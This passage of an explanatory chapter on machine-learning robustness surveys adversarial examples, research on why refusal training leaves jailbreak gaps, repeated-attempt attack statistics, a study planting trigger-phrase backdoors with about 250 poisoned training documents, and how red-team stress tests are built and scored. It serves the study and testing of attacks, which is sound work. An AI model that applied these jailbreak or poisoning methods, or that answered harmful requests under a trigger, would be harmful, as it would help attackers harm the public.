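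They also found that the examples transfer between models. Altered digits made for one network fooled a smaller network 20.3% of the time, while stronger random noise did not fool the smaller network at all. The rates were much lower for other pairs of networks. Even so, keeping a model secret gives only partial protection, because an attacker can look for errors in their own model and try them on someone else's.

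In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that deep networks are designed to behave in a nearly linear way, which makes them easier to train, and that this is enough to produce adversarial examples. Their linear explanation differed from the earlier suspicion that deep networks were vulnerable because they were so complicated. They tested a purely linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. It made errors on 1.6% of ordinary images and on 99% of altered ones, which people could still read. Training a network on random noise of the same size as the attack gave almost no protection, as would be expected if random signs cancel out.

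For deep networks, the linear explanation is at best approximate. Many of these networks consist of a large number of linear pieces joined together, and the strict version of the argument assumes that an image and its altered copy lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lie on different pieces, with more boundaries between pieces in the attacker's direction than in random directions. This refutes the strict version, but small aligned effects may still add up across pieces with similar slopes. The linear explanation also doesn't account for why a model's weights have the particular signs an attacker exploits.

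Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the answer in the data. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, and write the two possible answers as $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the answer, so that $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]>0$. It is robustly useful if it still does so after an attacker has made the worst permitted change:

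$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0$$

Ordinary training rewards only the first property. If images contain faint patterns that predict the answer but are easy to reverse, a model will learn them, and an attacker can then reverse them. Like the machine mark in the pneumonia example, these patterns are predictive in the training data but are not what a person would look at.

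To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues changed each training image slightly until an existing model assigned it to another class, then relabelled it with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog to a person might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new model on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
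|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time. The new models had evidently learned something true about ordinary images from changes that people can barely see. This would also explain why attacks transfer between models, since models trained separately on similar data are likely to learn the same patterns.

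*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) collected replies from several researchers. In *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), Goh found that some visible features leak into the version with random labels and account for a small part of its accuracy. Leakage can't explain the result in the last row, where the visible features consistently point to the wrong class and should lower the score. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh argued that the definition could count a mixture of a robust feature and a useless one as a useful, fragile feature. Ilyas and colleagues accepted the point but replied that a model trained on such mixtures would not have generalised as theirs did.

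In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a model on unaltered images with entirely wrong labels, and it too did well on the ordinary test. He concluded that the original experiment was a special case of learning from another model's errors. This makes the original result less surprising, but it doesn't show that the faint patterns are absent. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) claimed only that some adversarial examples come from flaws in one particular classifier, which I think is the best supported of these claims. He constructed examples that did not transfer and from which a new model could not learn, a possibility that Ilyas and colleagues had not ruled out. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) recognises both kinds, and calls those that make no direct use of features in the data "adversarial bugs".

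People seem able to see some of these patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which people guessed which label a computer had given to an adversarial image. For most of the images, they picked the computer's label much more often than chance would predict.

### Why refusal training leaves gaps

A jailbreak exploits a different weakness, in which the model gives a correct answer that it should have withheld. Developers train a language model first to predict text, then to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why models sometimes answer those requests anyway.

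Wei and colleagues call one way that safety training fails "competing objectives". Training penalises a model for refusing harmless requests as well as for granting harmful ones, so the model must balance helpfulness against caution. An attacker can frame a harmful request so that the model gives more weight to helpfulness. To test this explanation, the researchers changed one attack so that it no longer set the two aims against each other. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, complied with none of the test requests that used the changed attack.

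The other reason is mismatched generalisation. A language model learns its general abilities from a vast range of text, but learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples. It can therefore understand some requests in forms that the refusal training never covered. This is a covariate shift, because the input is unlike those on which the model learned to refuse, while the request's meaning and the right response, a refusal, stay the same. Wei and colleagues inferred the mismatch from the models' behaviour because they could not see the developers' training data.

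Wei and colleagues tested attacks based on these two ideas against OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Such attacks succeeded on all 32 requests in a set drawn from the two companies' own red teaming, though any on-topic answer counted as a success, regardless of its accuracy. Both models are long out of date, but the explanation has lasted, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) extends it with the hypothesis that attacks a model resists one at a time may succeed in combination, because the combination is less like anything in the safety training.

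Wei and colleagues argue that making models larger won't solve the problem by itself. Size doesn't remove a conflict between training objectives, and it may widen the mismatch by giving the model new abilities that its safety training doesn't cover. They conclude that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. This is a persuasive direction, but their two categories are broad and fitted to successful attacks, so they can't predict how often the next attack will work. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same two categories but warns that the specific reasons for these failures are still not well enough understood.

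### What repetition does to a small chance

The earlier sum for a classifier that errs on 2% of inputs applies to any attack that an adversary can repeat. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p=2\%$, the chance is 2% for one attempt, 40% for 25 and 87% for 100.

This formula may be inaccurate when the measured 2% is an average over many targets, such as different harmful requests, because success rates may differ greatly between targets. The table shows the share of targets on which the attacker succeeds at least once, for three sets of targets that all average 2% on a single attempt.

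| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 25 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% for every target | 2% | 40% | 87% |
| Spread evenly between 0% and 4% | 2% | 37% | 76% |
| 20% for one target in ten, 0% for the rest | 2% | 10% | 10% |

When targets vary in difficulty, attempts on the same target are not independent, because an early failure suggests that the target is hard. Putting the average success rate into the formula therefore overstates how many targets the attacker will break. The earlier estimate that 228 attempts would break 99% of targets holds only if every target has the same 2% chance of breaking on each attempt.

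Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in repeated jailbreak attempts against several language models, using 159 harmful requests. The formula described the results for each request well. Averaged over all requests, progress was much slower and followed a power law, in which the share of requests not yet broken after $k$ attempts eventually falls roughly as $k^{-b}$ for some constant $b$. If $b$ were one half, the attacker would need four times as many attempts to halve the remaining share. If every request instead had a fixed 2% chance of being broken on each attempt, another 35 attempts would always be enough to halve it.

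Schaeffer and colleagues proved that such a power law requires the chance of success to be spread across requests in a particular way, with enough requests close to zero. Llama 3 8B, a small model, had no such group. Every request succeeded within the number of attempts allowed, and the average success rate rose faster than a power law. A test with only a few attempts per request can't distinguish a request with a one-in-a-million chance of success from one that is safe.

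Attempts at the same target can also affect one another. An attacker who learns from failures has a better chance each time, so the formula can understate the risk. *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (2019), which is not about AI, found that people improved between attempts, but their runs of failure lasted longer than learning alone would predict. Some attackers presumably also get stuck on a poor approach. Repeating an input achieves nothing if the model always gives the same answer, and a defender who notices the failures may block the account before the hundredth attempt.

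### How many poisoned documents it takes

An attacker who poisons training data must act before developers train the model, and may get only one chance. Developers collect much of that data from the public web, where strangers can edit pages. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues, including researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

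The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models received more text, at about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, though some of the smaller models received half or double that amount. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. These were meant to create a backdoor that would make a model produce gibberish when its input contained a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The researchers ran every combination three times with different random seeds.

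The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the largest models and 0.0035% for the smallest. If an attacker needed to poison 0.1% of the training text, a figure used in earlier work, the 13-billion-parameter model would require about 155,000 documents of the same length.

Souly and colleagues also poisoned the later stage of training, in which a model learns to refuse harmful requests. The backdoor made the model comply with these requests when the trigger was present. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

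The experiment is good evidence against measuring this threat as a percentage of the training data, at least for models of up to 13 billion parameters. It doesn't establish that 250 documents would compromise a commercial chatbot. Gibberish is a simple behaviour, which the researchers chose because they could measure it during training. More complex behaviours may need more examples. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a related backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive the safety training that developers normally do afterwards.

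### Spam and fraud

Spam filters and fraud detectors constantly face opponents, but the people who run them often see only a gradual fall in accuracy. Suppose a bank's model catches 90% of 1,000 fraudulent payments a week. Some criminals notice which payments go through, and soon 400 of the 1,000 take a form that the model catches only 25% of the time. The model now catches 540 of the 600 unchanged payments and 100 of the 400 new ones, so its catch rate falls to 64%. In the bank's records this looks like concept shift, because payments of a kind that used to be harmless are now often fraudulent.

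The timing and location of the errors can help the bank distinguish ordinary drift from criminals adapting to the model. If criminals are adapting, new errors may follow an update of the model and involve payments that score just below the alarm threshold. A change in customers' habits has no particular reason to produce either pattern. The bank could also run a second model in the background that never blocks a payment. Ordinary drift should worsen both models' performance, whereas criminals who adapt to the first model should affect it more. The comparison is imperfect because fraud designed to pass one model may also pass the other.

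Retraining on recent cases is the usual remedy for drift, but it also exposes these systems to poisoning, because attackers wrote some of the messages and made some of the payments in the new training data. Vassilev and colleagues trace poisoning attacks on spam classification back to 2008.

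## Stress tests for changed conditions

A stress test for natural shift tries to measure the loss of accuracy before anyone relies on the model. The tester keeps some parts of the standard test, changes others, and compares the scores. Much of this work uses ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, on which researchers have compared image classifiers for more than a decade.

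### Five ways to build a test

The mildest change is to collect the test set again. Recht and colleagues did this for ImageNet by gathering new photographs of the same classes in a similar way to make ImageNetV2. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compared scores on the two sets for 78 models trained on ImageNet in the ordinary way. Every model did worse on the new photographs, although people do about equally well on both sets. ObjectNet, a crowdsourced set, shares 113 classes with ImageNet but deliberately varies the setting and position of each object. ResNet-50, a widely used network, gets about 76% of ImageNet right and 26% of ObjectNet, although the two figures cover different mixtures of classes.

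ImageNet-C keeps the photographs and their labels and damages the pixels. Hendrycks and Dietterich, who built it, applied 15 types of corruption, including noise, blur, snow and heavy compression, each at five levels of severity. Gupta and Passerone (2025), in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, therefore count 75 corruptions. If $E_{s,c}(f)$ is the error rate of model $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

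$$\mathrm{CE}_c(f)=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}(f)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}(\text{AlexNet})}$$

Dividing a model's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012, keeps a corruption that is hard for every model from dominating the result. If a model errs on 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% of foggy pictures as the fog thickens, and AlexNet errs on 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the model's corruption error for fog is 200/350, or 57%. The mean corruption error is the average over all 15 corruption types.

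Every damaged picture has an undamaged original, so the tester knows what caused a new mistake. But average accuracy can hide large differences between types of damage. D'Amour and colleagues found that, at the highest severity, ResNet-50 got 61% of pictures right after a change in brightness but only 9% after a change in contrast.

A third design trains a model on data from some places and tests it on data from another. WILDS, the best-known collection of such tests, contains ten real-world datasets, including satellite images and tissue slides, according to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026). Its tumour-detection task uses slides from five hospitals and tests the model on slides from a hospital that wasn't in the training data. The question and the possible answers stay the same, but everything that distinguishes one hospital from another changes at once.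 Wild-Time splits data by date instead, with earlier years for training and later years for testing. Because nobody has to specify in advance how two hospitals differ, the test can expose failures from causes its designers didn't anticipate. However, a drop in accuracy doesn't show which difference caused it.

Testers can also choose cases that a particular model gets wrong. For ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded many labelled photographs in 200 classes and kept only those that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to 0.5% on this set, the same as guessing. Among more accurate models, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. Much of the difficulty evidently came from weaknesses of ResNet-50 that better networks didn't share. Such a set can show whether a new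 model makes the same mistakes as an old one, but the score doesn't estimate accuracy in any real setting.

The simplest test for text models is to try them on another kind of writing. Li and colleagues report that reading-comprehension models trained on Wikipedia do poorly on newspaper articles, Reddit posts and product reviews. A behavioural checklist, which Ribeiro and colleagues proposed in 2020, can show more precisely what has gone wrong. The tester writes rules that the model should obey and generates many small cases for each. For example, a typing error must not change the model's rating of a film review from favourable to unfavourable, and an added complaint must not make the rating more favourable.

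Stress tests are good at catching shortcuts. Models that judge whether one sentence follows from another tend to predict that it does when the two share many words, so testers write pairs that share nearly all their words but contradict each other. D'Amour and colleagues used matched sentences to look for stereotypes. They had a language model score how similar a sentence about a walking doctor was to the same sentence about a man, and then to the same sentence about a woman. If the model doesn't associate the job with either sex, the two scores should be equal on average.

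### Effective robustness

A generally better model will usually score higher on a shifted test too, whether or not it handles the shift unusually well. Taori and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical models. The first scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted test, while the second scores 90% and 76%. The second scores higher under shift, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with five for the first.

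To separate the two effects, Taori and colleagues first ask how well an ordinary model of the same standard accuracy would do under the shift. They plot both accuracies for many ordinary models, on a log-odds scale, and draw the straight line that fits best. Let $\beta(x)$ be the shifted accuracy that this line predicts for a model with standard accuracy $x$. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is then

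$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big)$$

Suppose the fit shows that a particular shift halves an ordinary model's odds of a right answer. At 80% standard accuracy, the odds drop from 4:1 to 2:1, or 66.7% accuracy, so the first invented model has an effective robustness of 75 − 66.7 = +8.3 points. At 90%, they drop from 9:1 to 4.5:1, or 81.8% accuracy, so the second model's effective robustness is 76 − 81.8 = −5.8 points.

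A model can have positive effective robustness and still be less accurate under shift than the model it was made from. Suppose the developers made the first model by modifying an ordinary one that scored 88% on the standard test and 78.6% under shift, exactly on the line. The modification would have produced 8.3 points of effective robustness but lowered accuracy under shift by 3.6 points. Taori and colleagues therefore also report the change in accuracy under shift, which they call relative robustness.

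"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" tested 204 models under 213 conditions. The models included 86 whose developers had tried to make them robust through special training or design. Many of these had effective robustness against artificial corruptions, but most had little or none on new, unaltered photographs. Across the models without standard training, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on corrupted images and −0.05 with resistance to adversarial attack. Robustness to some individual corruptions, such as blur and brightness, predicted natural robustness better than average robustness across corruptions did, but training a model on those corruptions didn't make it robust to natural shifts.

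Training on larger and more varied collections of images was the only approach that helped with several natural shifts, but the gains were small and didn't always appear. Models trained on a billion Instagram pictures had an effective robustness of 1.5 points, while one trained on 300 million of Google's images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points. At best, extra data cut the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5.

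The lack of transfer appears mainly in tests on ordinary photographs. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects, some models trained on artificially altered images had an effective robustness of 11 points or more. All of the models date from 2020 or earlier, so the exact figures are weak evidence about today's systems. Developers still need to correct for standard accuracy, because a higher score on a shifted test may only mean that the model is more accurate in general.

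### Accuracy on the line

A straight-line fit to standard accuracy explained nearly all the variation in shifted accuracy among ordinary models on ImageNetV2 ($r^2=1.00$ after rounding) and 95% of it on ObjectNet. In 2021, Miller and colleagues found similar lines for many other shifts and called the pattern "accuracy on the line".

If the pattern held everywhere, developers could prepare for unknown conditions just by improving ordinary accuracy. Accuracy would still drop after a shift, but the best model before the shift would remain the best. The pattern would also suggest that harmful shortcuts are rare, because models that relied heavily on one, like the machine mark in the pneumonia example, would fall well below the line.

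*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that the pattern is an artefact of the test sets. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* illustrates the problem with a model that has learned to identify cows by the pasture around them. If new photographs from another country also show cows on grass, the shortcut helps on both test sets, and accuracy on one still tracks accuracy on the other. The shortcut would lower accuracy only on a test with cows on sand or camels on grass.

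In a second paper, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in existing tests. They trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which test examples each one got right. They then used a search program called OODSelect to look for a set of examples on which models with higher standard accuracy tended to do worse. To guard against chance patterns, they used some of the models to choose the set and others to check it.

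Researchers trained models on four collections of chest X-rays and tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. Across the whole test set, the correlation between the models' accuracy on standard test data and their accuracy on the new images was 0.86. On 55,000 of the new images, or 77%, it was −0.60. Models that did better overall did worse on some recognisable groups, including patients with disease of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. In a wildlife test, the correlation was 0.89 for all the photographs from a new camera site and −0.77 for a selected set of up to 1,000. The selected photographs more often showed animals partly hidden or in infrared, while the rest tended to show them centred and in daylight, like those in the training data.

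Two checks make it hard to dismiss this result as an oddity found by searching through tens of thousands of images. Randomly chosen sets of images kept the strong positive correlation, and sets of the most often misclassified images had a correlation near zero, so the selected images weren't merely hard or wrongly labelled. The reversed set made up about half of a test on toxic comments but only 6% of a test on recognising objects in sketches.

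A correlation of −0.60 shows the direction of a trend but not its size. If better models do worse on 77% of the images and the overall correlation is still strongly positive, the models' accuracy on that 77% must differ fairly little. By my arithmetic, it can vary at most about half as much there as on the remaining images. I therefore read the X-ray result as strong evidence that an average can hide a reversed trend, but much weaker evidence that choosing the model with the best standard score does serious harm. A hospital also can't use OODSelect to identify the affected patients in advance, because the search needs their diagnoses.

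### Underspecification

The line compares models whose standard accuracies are far apart, so it doesn't help a developer choose between models that all score 76%. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on the standard test. In their retraining experiments, an arbitrary choice, often the random seed, determined which of these models the procedure returned. The seed is the number that sets a network's starting values and the order in which it sees its examples.

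To measure the effect, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in the seed. They also made 30 copies of a larger network, BiT. These all started from the same weights, which came from training on 300 million images, and differed only in the final stage of training on ImageNet. The table gives each group's average accuracy and, in brackets, the standard deviation between copies, both in percentage points. The corruptions are at the highest severity.

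| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (standard) | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

If the spread is roughly bell-shaped, two randomly chosen copies of ResNet-50 will differ by about 0.1 points on the standard test and 2.7 points on pixelated images. A copy's standard score didn't reliably predict its score on corrupted images, nor did its score on one type of corruption reliably predict its score on another. More training data raised every average but didn't remove the problem.

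Systems designed for clinics showed the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues made ten copies of a model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, and tested them on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. The copies differed more in accuracy on the new camera than on the standard test. Two of them had almost identical calibration on all four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one. Some extra variation would be expected by chance with only 287 photographs from the new camera, but a statistical test that allowed for the smaller sample still found a difference ($p=0.007$). A similar test of a skin model suggested that copies also varied in how well they worked for patients of different skin types, though the researchers call that result exploratory.

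Copies of BERT, an early language model, also differed in how much they relied on gender stereotypes, even though they all identified which person a pronoun referred to with 96.0% to 96.5% accuracy.

Testers should therefore test the exact copy that will go into use, because another copy trained the same way may behave differently. Anyone who claims that a new method improves robustness should train several copies with it, since a three-point gain on pixelated images could easily come from a lucky random seed.

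### Robots under changed conditions

A robot completes a task through a series of actions, so conditions can change partway through as well as before it starts. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), by researchers at Huazhong University of Science and Technology and several other universities, tests both situations. It builds on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks such as picking up a tin of soup and putting it in a basket. The programs being tested, called policies, turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

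Many policies now get nearly perfect scores on LIBERO, but the researchers found that a robot still made the grasping movement after they removed the object it was supposed to pick up. It also moved in almost the same way when they replaced the instruction with meaningless symbols. These selected examples don't prove that the policies have memorised their tasks, but they gave the researchers reason to test more systematically.

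The researchers defined 22 static shifts, which are in place before the robot starts, and 20 runtime shifts, which occur while it is working. Either kind might move the basket or the camera, but the goal stays the same. People checked six times that each altered task was still possible. The researchers then tested 17 policies on eight tasks. The table gives average success rates for seven of the policies.

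| Policy | Standard conditions | Static shifts | Runtime shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 68.7% | 81.8% |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.5% | 70.8% | 72.2% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 76.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 58.9% | 64.6% |
| π0.5 | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.8% |
| π0 | 63.8% | 38.6% | 35.3% |

Across all 17 policies, success under standard conditions ranged from 63.8% to 98.5%. Static shifts lowered it by 25.1 to 41.8 points and runtime shifts by 16.7 to 32.5. The two policies with the lowest standard scores also did worst under shift, so the standard test has some value, but it is nearly useless for choosing among the best policies. The top five are within 1.4 points of each other under standard conditions but more than 15 points apart under static shifts. FastWAM beats π0.5 by 4.5 points on the standard tasks but loses to it by 10.8 under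 static shifts.

The averages depend heavily on which changes the researchers chose. Under one static shift, which affects how the robot carries out commands, 15 policies each succeeded at most 5% of the time, while X-VLA succeeded 71.7% of the time and LingBot-VA 86.7%. Rewording the instruction reduced success only slightly, but that is weak evidence that the policies understood the new wording, because some behaved much the same when given nonsense. Timing also mattered, though not always in the expected direction. LingBot-VA succeeded 6.3% of the time when the camera changed before the task began, and 60.8% when a similar change came during the task.

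The researchers also combined shifts. In one pairing, five policies succeeded between 69.6% and 99.2% of the time with either change alone. If the two changes caused failures independently, Cosmos Policy would have succeeded about 87% of the time with both present, but it succeeded 12.9% of the time. Testing changes separately can therefore greatly overestimate how well a policy handles them together. However, all five policies succeeded between 9% and 13% of the time with both changes, close to one task in eight, and the test had eight tasks. The combination may have made seven of them almost impossible for any policy. A trial with a person steering the robot could help show whether those tasks can still be completed.

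Slow reactions only partly explained why the robots failed after a disturbance. Giving policies more frequent observations of the scene helped some and hurt others. Pausing after the disturbance raised success by 19 to 28 points for four of the five policies tested and lowered it by 16 points for the fifth.

Eight simulated tasks are too few to settle which policy is the most robust, and a difference of three or four points between two policies is weak evidence. The gap between standard and shifted performance is a more reliable finding because it is large and appears in every policy.

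### Shifts nobody imagined

A shift benchmark covers only the changes its makers thought of or happened to collect. Taori and colleagues concede that a model that solved every shift in their study could still fail on others. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) challenges the assumption that scores on shifted datasets reflect how a model is likely to fail in use. It compares those scores with known faults of question-answering models.

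Models with new abilities can also fail in new ways. Tests for models that handle both images and text still mostly blur or alter the image, according to *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026). These changes test how well a model perceives the image, but a model that reasons in steps can perceive it correctly and still go wrong because of a misleading detail.

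*On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduces DeepBench, which helps test designers anticipate changes by using a language model to generate realistic corruptions for a particular use. The researchers applied it to six fields and found that robustness varied substantially between models. Tailoring the corruptions should make a test more relevant to its setting, but the list of changes still comes from what has been written about that setting. Testing on data from hospitals and years left out of training protects better against unexpected changes, though a sixth hospital may still differ from the first five in some new way.

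Publishing a benchmark weakens it further. Along with its tests, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* includes 39,390 recorded demonstrations of robots coping with the same kinds of change on other tasks. Fine-tuning π0.5 on a small set of demonstrations raised its average success on five types of change from 47.9% to 70.1%. Most of the gain came from obstacles in the robot's path, where success rose from about 20% to 96%. This improvement is useful where obstacles are expected, but as more developers train on these demonstrations, the benchmark's changes will no longer be new to the systems it tests.

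A related objection is that training data drawn from a large part of the web may already include the test conditions. A condition is a shift only relative to the training data, so snow is new to a model trained on summer photographs but not to one trained on a billion pictures of every kind. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the usual definition of domain generalization requires an unseen test domain but doesn't explicitly address models that start from pretrained weights.

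How much this matters depends on what the training data contained. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026), a paper on language models, distinguishes exact copies of test items, items with the same meaning, and other material from the same source. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), researchers put copies of a mathematics test into the training text of language models. Scores rose with the number of copies, most sharply at around 100, and further training on fresh text weakened the effect.

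Training data that merely resembles the test is less of a problem. A model trained on many snowy images does handle snow better, which benefits its users. But its score on a snow test is not a sign of how it will handle conditions that were absent from its training. Such resemblance may also explain part of the advantage that Taori and colleagues found for larger datasets, because a billion varied photographs probably include many that look like those in ObjectNet.

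The safest test data are therefore records that didn't exist when the model was trained, as in Wild-Time or the later prompts in the LENS study, or records that never left the place where people will use the model. A hospital considering buying a diagnostic model can test it on last month's patient records. If it publishes those records, they may end up in the next model's training data, and the hospital will need new ones.

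## Stress tests against an attacker who adapts

An attacker reacts to the model, unlike a natural shift such as a new camera. A stress test for attacks therefore needs a person or program that tries an attack, looks at the result and uses it to improve the next attempt. Published tests differ greatly in how hard the attacker tries.

### Building the test

The tester first defines a threat model. For example, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) compared commercial language models for the nonprofit research group FAR.AI in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They assumed a black-box attacker who mostly uses publicly available techniques to get help with cyber attacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

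Next, the tester lists target behaviours, the things the model should never do. Timm and colleagues wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 for each of five domains (they merged radiological and nuclear). For half of the requests, outside experts judged whether each was technically sound and whether it could have an innocent purpose. A model that answers a request with a plausible innocent purpose may not have failed. The experts partly disagreed about chemistry and explosives, where much of the knowledge also has industrial uses. As a check, the researchers sent the requests without any attack, and every model declined nearly all of the chemistry and explosives requests. Without this baseline, a tester can't tell how much of the harmful help is due to the attack.

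The tester must then choose an attacker.

| Attacker | How it works | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set | Sends attacks prepared in advance | Cheap, and the same for every model | Misses anything new |
| Search program | Varies an attack, keeps the versions that score best and repeats | Adapts with little human labour | May need a great many queries |
| Trained model | Learns from its scores what to propose next | Improves with practice | Needs computing power and a reliable score |
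| People | Try an idea, watch the result and revise | Inventive | Expensive, and vary in skill |

A fixed set is a static attack, and the others are adaptive. Timm and colleagues call an attack adaptive if the attacker uses the target's responses to search for a better one. By their definition, a program that rewrites a request once, without seeing the target's response, is still static.

A grader then decides which attempts succeeded. Timm and colleagues used a language model to give each reply three scores: how fully it complied, whether it addressed the request, and how much of the harmful content on a prepared list it contained. An attempt counted as a success only if all three scores passed a threshold. This is much stricter than counting every reply that isn't a refusal as a success.

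Finally, the tester counts how many harmless requests the model refuses. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless requests it answers, giving more weight to the first. Both sets of requests concern the same kinds of harm, so a model can't do well by avoiding a whole subject. FAR.AI's headline figures cover only successful attacks and their cost, so they don't account for refusals of harmless requests.

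Refusing a sensitive request can be the wrong response. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) defines the aim of a safety test as measuring whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports the company's example of a model that declines every question about suicide. Such a model would score well on refusals but fail to direct a person in crisis towards help.

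### What a success rate counts

The results of a single stress test can be described in several correct ways, so a developer and a critic could each choose the description that suits them. Suppose a tester makes 20 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests, and 40 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, all on the same five requests. The attack success rate is 4% per attempt, or 10% of requests within 20 attempts. The time to the first success is six hours, and the whole test costs $80, an average of $2 per success. The tester has not found a universal jailbreak, since no strategy worked on most of the requests.

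The rate per attempt is the easiest to measure and is most relevant to a casual attacker who tries once. The rate within $k$ attempts better reflects the risk from a persistent attacker but, for the reasons given earlier, a tester usually can't calculate it from the average rate per attempt.

Tests also differ in what they count as an attempt. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by the safety-testing company Gray Swan, includes results from the company's open red-teaming competitions, which count every message a participant sends as an attempt. In one set of results covering 26 models, participants made 5.7 million attempts and achieved 157,308 breaks, or 2.8%. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants achieved any breaks, averaging 133 each. The 2.8% figure therefore doesn't describe the typical participant, who never succeeded, or the skilled ones.

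The number of hours it takes to break a model is closer to what a developer wants to know about a determined expert. Davies (2025) uses this measure in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about work at the UK AI Security Institute, but concedes that it is rough because it depends on the team's skill and prior knowledge. Davies's team broke one model in about ten minutes because a public attack they already had worked on it.

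A dollar figure lets readers compare the cost of breaking a defence with an attacker's likely budget, but only for the attack method that the tester priced. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), explains that its figures measure how hard it is to find an attack with FAR.AI's own tools and are not market prices.

Hours and dollars measure only how hard a jailbreak is to find. Once someone has posted a universal jailbreak, others can use it with almost no time or money until the developer blocks it. Neither measure shows how much damage a jailbreak would allow, which an industry body has begun to grade separately, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*.

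### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

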